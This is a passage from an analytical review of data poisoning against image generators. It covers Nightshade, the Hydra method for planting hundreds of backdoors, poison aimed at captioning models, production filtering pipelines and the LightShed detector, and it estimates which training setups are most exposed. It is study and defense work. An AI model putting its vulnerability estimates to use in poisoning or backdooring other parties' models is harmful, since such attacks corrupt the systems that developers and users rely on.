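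A better test would use four training sets of 50,000 image-caption pairs. The first would be clean, the second would have 20,000 shuffled captions, the third would have 400 poison samples for each of 50 concepts, and the fourth would have 40 for each of 500. Each set would need several training runs, with the same learning rate and number of steps across all four sets. If the number of conflicting concepts matters, the fourth set should do clearly more damage than the third.

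The closest existing evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset, on which Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch with up to all ten classes poisoned. With eight classes poisoned, a third of the training data had the wrong label, but the model still drew the two untouched classes correctly 87.4% of the time. A large share of poisoned data is therefore not enough to break a model that has only ten classes to learn, which fits their theory. Their ImageNet experiment is less informative because the drop in accuracy for untouched classes, from 73.5% to 19.0%, occurred only when every pair in the update had the wrong label.

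Training on clean data also repairs some of the damage. Ding and colleagues trained the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model in which perturbed poison had attacked 500 concepts on 30,000 clean pairs. Accuracy across all words rose from 56.6% to 73.3%, recovering half of the loss. The gains slowed after the first 10,000 pairs.

### Five hundred backdoors without a collapse

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced Hydra, a method designed to plant hundreds of backdoors in one model while keeping it usable. In their main test, eight attackers took turns fine-tuning the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and together added 500 pairs of source and destination concepts. Each backdoor has a rare word as its trigger.

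Hydra first searches for trigger words that pull a prompt towards its destination without disturbing other concepts. It then trains the text encoder and the denoiser on three kinds of sample: ordinary pairs, poisoned pairs, and ordinary pairs with a trigger added to the caption and the image unchanged. The third kind trains the model to ignore a trigger that appears with the wrong concept.

With all 500 backdoors in place, human raters found the destination concept in 97.5% of pictures from triggered prompts and judged 96.6% of pictures from ordinary prompts to be correct. FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1. A model can evidently keep working with 500 false associations, so their number alone doesn't cause a collapse.

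Contradiction is a more likely cause of the collapse, as Ding and colleagues argue, because ordinary captions contradict Nightshade's poison but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. But Hydra's attackers also control the training, change the text encoder and deliberately include clean data, so its success doesn't establish which of these prevented a collapse.

Wang and colleagues also ran Nightshade on the same 500 pairs, with much milder results than in the original study. Human raters judged 59.1% of pictures for ordinary prompts still correct, and FID was 21.6, compared with 47.4 for SDXL in the original study. Each human figure comes from 100 pictures judged by one person each, so a single run has a margin of error of about ten points. Going from 50 to 500 pairs lowered the share of correct pictures from 83.2% to 59.1% but barely changed FID. The pictures stayed about as realistic but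 showed the wrong thing more often, which looks more like spillover between words than a collapse into noise.

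## What carries over to production image generators

In the Nightshade experiments, Shan and colleagues put the poison samples directly into the training set. For a poisoned picture on the web to get into a production generator's training set, a company's crawler has to find it and several filters have to let it through. A captioning model will usually replace its caption. The generator is then trained further on cleaner data. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe these steps in enough detail to compare them with the experiments.

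### How a picture gets into the training set

Companies that train image generators discard most of the images they collect. Tencent began with more than 10 billion raw images and kept under 45% of them, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a cut from about 10 billion image-caption pairs to 1.3 billion, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a cut from about 5 billion images to 600 million. In these three pipelines, an average image has a 12 to 45% chance of being kept.

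Much of the training data doesn't come from a fresh crawl of the web. The pool for WeLM-Image also includes internal, public and licensed collections, and *HiDream-I1* (2025) combines web data with copyrighted images the company already held. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists about 326 million pairs from named public data sets, plus 48 million pictures made by another generator. One of those data sets, Conceptual 12M, is a list of web addresses compiled in 2021, so a picture published today can enter it only if an attacker takes over one of the addresses.

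A single decision can also exclude a whole website. For its public data set, *MONET* (2026) removes every image whose address contains the name of a known stock-photo provider. Tencent drops all images from any source with a high proportion of AI-generated pictures. The share of poisoned images that a company collects therefore depends heavily on where people post them, and could be close to zero or close to 100% for any one site.

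The next step is deduplication, which removed about 20% of the images collected for HiDream-I1. For Mage-Flow, the developers used a copy-detection model that recognises a picture even after light edits. Within each data set, they grouped pictures with a similarity above 0.9 and kept the best-quality one from each group. Nightshade makes a light edit to an existing photograph, so if the clean original is also in the pool, the filter may treat the two as duplicates and keep only one. An artist who posted a clean copy years ago and a poisoned copy last month could therefore lose the poisoned one. New work that exists online only in its poisoned form wouldn't have this problem.

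Other filters look for blur, low resolution, watermarks, sexual content and poor composition. Many artists watermark the work they post, so a watermark filter may remove their pictures, poisoned or not. But companies change these rules. ByteDance's Seedream 2.0 excluded pictures with watermarks, overlaid text and similar flaws, which made up about 35% of its collection. For the next version, the developers kept such pictures and ignored only the flawed areas during training, which gave them 21.7% more data (*Seedream 3.0 Technical Report*, 2025).

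Stricter filtering can also make a generator worse. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares models trained on a deduplicated data set with and without an additional filter. After 1.6 million training steps, the model trained on the filtered data did worse on three of four overall measures, and its score for drawing text was 0.12, compared with 0.52 without the filter. The developers left the additional filter out. A company that filters less to keep its data varied may also let more poison through.

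### New captions and later training

Production generators differ most from the early poisoning experiments in their captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 generators and found that every documented generator since OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2023 used a vision-language model, a language model that can also read images, to write captions. This team is different from the one behind the hateful-meme experiments, and four of its six members also worked on Nightshade.

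Developers replace web captions with machine-written ones because web captions are poor. *Lens* (2026) describes them as often short and sometimes incorrect, and reports that detailed machine captions gave the best pictures in a comparison of three small generators. For *LLaDA-Image* (2026), the developers wrote captions from the image content alone. If a company recaptions every picture this way, mismatched-caption poison stops working, because a picture of a cat gets a caption about a cat.

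Some companies still use a few of the original captions. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three groups of data, one with original captions, one with machine captions and one with both. The original captions include names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioning model doesn't recognize. The developers used two alignment filters to remove mismatches from the original-caption group. The MOSS-Image filtering experiment used a machine caption with 80% probability and presumably the original caption otherwise. Mismatched captions can therefore still enter the training data, but much less easily than in Nightshade's experiments.

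Perturbed poison doesn't need a false caption, so new captions don't remove it, though they may change its strength. Nightshade's captions centre on the target word, while Tencent's training captions run from about 30 to 1,000 words. In a long caption, "dog" is only one of many words that the model could link to the strange features in the picture. Mage-Flow's developers use short phrases alongside longer descriptions, which would be closer to the original experiments. Testing the same poison with short and long captions would show how much caption length matters.

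Training then proceeds in stages. Mage-Flow trained first on 1.2 billion pairs, then on a cleaner 600 million, then 300 million, and finally 150 million chosen for supervised fine-tuning. The minimum score for visual appeal rose from 4.5 in the first stage to 6.5 in the last, and the watermark limit fell from 0.5 to 0.05. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also describes tightening the filters as training moves to higher resolutions.

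A poison sample that passes only the first filter influences the model early in training, and the model then trains on hundreds of millions of other pairs. If an average concept were as common in Mage-Flow's final 150 million pairs as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 250,000 of those pairs would relate to it, compared with about 330 in Shan and colleagues' test of how long the damage lasts. But a poisoned picture attractive enough to pass every filter would appear in all four stages, including the last, when its effect has the least time to fade.

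Developers also adjust how often each concept appears in the training data. Nightshade works best on rare concepts, but the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) notes that developers increasingly retrieve examples of these rather than relying on whatever they scrape. Additional clean examples would dilute the poison. If a company instead repeats the few pictures it has, it also repeats any poisoned ones among them.

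Many generators go through preference tuning as the last stage of training. Mage-Flow's tuning used about 20,000 prompts, of which 6,000 tested whether the picture matched the prompt's meaning, and a vision-language model judged the results. If a poisoned generator drew a cat for "dog", the judge would give it a low score, and training would push it back towards drawing dogs. This works only if the prompts include "dog" and the poisoned generator still draws a dog occasionally. With 6,000 prompts, many less common words would get no such check.

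Shan and colleagues tested alignment filtering and machine captions separately, and their continued-training arm resembles a later stage of production training. Their main experiments leave out source selection, deduplication, filtering for visual quality, repeated rounds of stricter data selection, and preference tuning.

### What companies keep to themselves

The developers most likely to matter to an attacker publish the least about their models. The HunyuanImage 3.0 report describes the leading image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana, as mostly closed. Wu and colleagues found no concrete information about the training data or captions for three of the 13 generators they examined, including FLUX, whose weights anyone can download. They established that OpenAI and Google wrote captions with their own in-house models, while the other documented developers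 since 2023 used public models.

Published weights help with one part of the problem by revealing the image encoder. Mage-Flow's encoder imitates the public FLUX.2 encoder so closely that its developers could swap the two with little change in benchmark results. Poison made for one might therefore work on the other, although nobody appears to have tested this. For a closed generator, an outsider usually doesn't know the encoder, the websites its training pictures came from, the filter thresholds, or the number of pictures per concept.

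### Nightshade's own filter tests

The alignment filter found 47% of the Nightshade samples at a 10% false alarm rate, but Shan and colleagues report that removing those samples lowered the attack's success by less than four percentage points. A second filter, which discarded pairs with unusually high training loss, left 159 of 300 poison samples in the data.

The attack survived partly because it began with so many poison samples. Fifty were enough for a success rate of 70 to 80%, so the remaining 159 should still have had most of the full effect. Losing 47% would matter much more if the attacker started with barely enough samples, and making up for the loss would take almost twice as many.

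The 47% figure also casts some doubt on Shan and colleagues' explanation that the perturbation has little effect on an alignment model. If the filter couldn't distinguish Nightshade samples from clean pairs at all, it should have removed about 10% of each. It removed nearly five times that share of the Nightshade samples, so the poisoned pairs did differ detectably from clean ones, whether because of the perturbation or the way the attackers chose the captions and photographs.

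A false alarm rate of 10% is also low by production standards. The developers of HunyuanImage 3.0, Mage-Flow and WeLM-Image discarded between 55% and 88% of their raw data. A company willing to lose half its clean pairs could catch more poison with a stricter threshold, though the test doesn't show how much more. The MOSS-Image result suggests that such a filter might also remove useful variety.

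Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning by replacing all the original captions with ones generated by BLIP, a vision-language model, and training on the result. The attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points, because the new captions usually still mentioned the target concept or something related to it.

This result depends on BLIP captioning poisoned images roughly as a person would. For a poisoned photograph of a dog, BLIP produces the caption "dog", and the generator learns to connect that word with features of a cat. If the perturbation had misled BLIP as it misleads the generator's encoder, the caption would have been "cat". The generator would then have learned to connect "cat" with features of a cat, and the poison would have been harmless.

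A better captioning model therefore doesn't help a company against Nightshade, and could even make the attack more reliable by naming the dog every time. Caption checks would also fail unless the models that run them happened to react to the perturbation. LLaDA-Image uses a second pass to remove captions that mention things missing from the picture, and Tencent compares each caption with the entities that separate programs detect, but a visible dog with an accurate caption should pass both checks.

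### Poison aimed at the captioning model

Attackers can also exploit machine-written captions. Wu and colleagues altered ordinary pictures so that a captioning model described them as something else. For example, a picture of a statue might get a caption about a cat. The company's own software then produces the mismatched image and caption, without the attacker supplying a false caption.

"On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling" tests an attack that alters images so that captioning models describe them incorrectly. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of three public captioning models. When Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX were trained on the resulting image-caption pairs, 94 to 99% of the attacks on specific prompts succeeded. The attack also succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google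 and Microsoft, even though the attacker had no access to the models behind them.

The test on commercial services comes closer than the other experiments to a company's closed pipeline, but it covers only one step. Google may not caption its training data with the model it sells to customers, and the test doesn't measure how many such pictures a company would collect. Caption checks are also a greater obstacle to this attack than to Nightshade, since a second model may detect that the picture shows a statue. In LLaDA-Image's pipeline, though, the checking model is also one of the two that write the captions, so a picture that misleads it during captioning may also mislead it during the check.

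Wu and colleagues argue that perturbed poison made for one generator is likely to have little effect on another, and present attacks on captioning models as a way around this. Their claim fits poorly with Nightshade's transfer test, in which the attack had success rates of 72 to 90% even between mismatched models. It may still hold for generators newer than the four tested.

### A detector trained on Nightshade's output

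A general alignment filter is trained without examples of poison. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a detector on poisoned pictures made with the publicly available protection tools. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The system can also undo much of the poison's effect, so a company could keep the pictures for training.

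At that rate, the detector would miss only about four of 20,000 poisoned pictures. False alarms would hardly matter to a company either. If the test had included 10,000 clean pictures, for example, and the detector had flagged none of them, the true false alarm rate could still be up to about 0.03%. At 0.03%, the company would wrongly discard 3 million pictures out of 10 billion, when it is already discarding billions for other reasons.

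The 99.98% figure applies to pictures from the same tools that supplied the training examples. A different program, or a new version of Nightshade, might produce pictures that the detector doesn't recognise, at least until its developers retrain it. A company can download each new version as easily as an artist can, so it should usually be able to catch up. Poisoned pictures already in circulation can't change, so a detector trained to recognise them will keep working on them.

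*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* supports the general finding, describing the signals that Glaze and Nightshade leave as "consistently detectable". But a company still has to choose to look for them, and none of the filters listed in the reports on Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Mage-Flow is meant to find poison.

Foerster and colleagues present their work as a warning to artists and a reason to build better protection. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster as saying that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of companies training on their work. Neither Cambridge's announcement nor TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) includes a response from the Nightshade team.

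### From published pictures to poison in training

The number of working poison samples in a training set depends on three quantities:

$$n_{\text{train}} = P \times c \times f$$

Here *P* is the number of poisoned pictures published for one target concept, *c* is the share of them the company collects, and *f* is the share of collected pictures that survive filtering with their effect intact. The experiments measure what happens once *n_train* samples are in the data. They provide little evidence about *c*, and the filter tests cover only part of *f*.

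Suppose artists publish 100,000 poisoned pictures of dogs, and a company builds a training set of 600 million pairs from a pool of 5 billion, the same sizes as in WeLM-Image. The table shows what happens to the pictures at each stage of the pipeline.

| Step | Value used | Where the value comes from | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 100,000 | Assumed | 100,000 |
| Collected by the company | 10% | Assumed | 10,000 |
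| Kept after general filtering | 12% | Overall rate in *WeLM-Image*, assumed to apply equally to poison | 1,200 |
| Missed by an alignment filter | 53% | Shan and colleagues' test | 636 |
| Still effective on the company's encoder | 50% | Assumed | 318 |

The earlier estimates for an average concept in 600 million pairs were 20,000 to 87,000 poison samples, so 318 would be too few by a factor of about 60 to 270. With the same percentages, artists would have to publish 6 million to 27 million poisoned pictures of dogs to reach those estimates.

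The result depends strongly on the assumptions. If the company collected half of the pictures, kept 45% of them, had no alignment filter and used an encoder on which every sample worked, 22,500 would remain, just above the lower estimate. If it also ran a detector as good as LightShed, about five would remain.

General filtering doesn't by itself protect a company against poisoning. If a filter removes 88% of both the poisoned and the clean dog pictures, the share of dog pictures that are poisoned stays the same. The company benefits because it started from a larger pool, which contained more clean dog pictures. An alignment filter or detector helps more directly because it removes a larger proportion of the poison than of the clean data.

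The formula also assumes that all 100,000 pictures train the model toward the same wrong image. If some artists' pictures taught it to draw dogs as cats and others' taught it to draw them as toasters or bicycles, the updates would partly cancel. Coordinating thousands of artists would be easier than producing millions of pictures, but the experiments with a single attacker assume that coordination.

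### Where the experiments match best

The evidence is strongest for small updates to public models and weakest for closed generators.

| Setting, from best match to worst | Closest experiment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Company and hobby fine-tunes of open checkpoints | Nightshade's continued-training arm | Hobbyists often train on a few hand-picked pictures |
| Periodic updates of a base model | The same arm | Real updates may contain far more data, with stricter filters |
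| New training runs at web scale | Nightshade's from-scratch arm | The experiment used 1 million clean pairs |
| Closed generators with curated data | The captioning attack on commercial services | Nearly every step of the pipeline is unknown |

The experiment's setup most closely resembles that of a small company that updates a public checkpoint with freshly scraped pictures. Such a company may not have the staff to build a ten-step filter. In the experiment, 200 perturbed samples gave a success rate of about 90%. Assuming that half of the samples would lose their effect, about 400 in the company's scrape would be enough. An art website scraped in full could plausibly supply them.

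Hobbyist training resembles the experiment less closely. Hobbyists often train a LoRA add-on on a few dozen pictures, and tests by Chen and colleagues found that Nightshade had almost no effect at that scale, although those tests had different goals. Training on one artist's protected pictures to copy that artist's style is closer to the Glaze experiments.

Large companies that update a base model do so in much the same way as the experiment, but with far more data. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes setting aside 1 billion images for later training stages, 10,000 times the clean data in Nightshade's update. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which covers an image editor, lists continued pre-training followed by supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. An attack would have to affect the model during continued pre-training, and the effect would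 have to last through the two later stages.

Even the number of poison samples needed to affect a new web-scale training run must be extrapolated. Most of the mismatched-caption results also don't carry over when captions are machine-generated, which leaves only the results for perturbed poison samples and the attack on captioning models.

Closed generators come last because information about their pipelines is missing, and those pipelines could be strong or weak. A company that trains mainly on licensed photographs may collect almost no poison, while one that scrapes widely and keeps varied data, as MOSS-Image's developers chose to do, may collect a great deal. An outsider can't determine from the experiments which of these describes a particular product.

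### Evidence from deployed generators

There appears to be no documented case of this kind of poison harming a production generator. The LightShed announcements don't mention one, although there was good reason to, and neither do the data sections of the reports on Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Mage-Flow.

The absence of a documented case is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred. A company that found one corrupted word could repair it without telling anyone. Users might also mistake the damage for an ordinary failure, since unpoisoned generators sometimes draw the wrong object. But without a documented case, claims of real damage rest on the laboratory results alone.

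Download counts can't fill this gap. According to the LightShed project's website, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total. That total includes downloads of Glaze, which is no better at corrupting a word than plain mismatched captions. It also doesn't show how many people used the software, how many pictures they published, or whether any company trained on them, so it isn't a value for *P* in the formula above.

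Outsiders could look for damage by testing successive versions of a generator on words that artists often poison and on equally rare words that they don't. If images got worse only for the first group, poison would be one possible explanation. A company could check more directly by running a detector on the pictures it has collected and publishing the number of Nightshade samples for each concept, before and after filtering.
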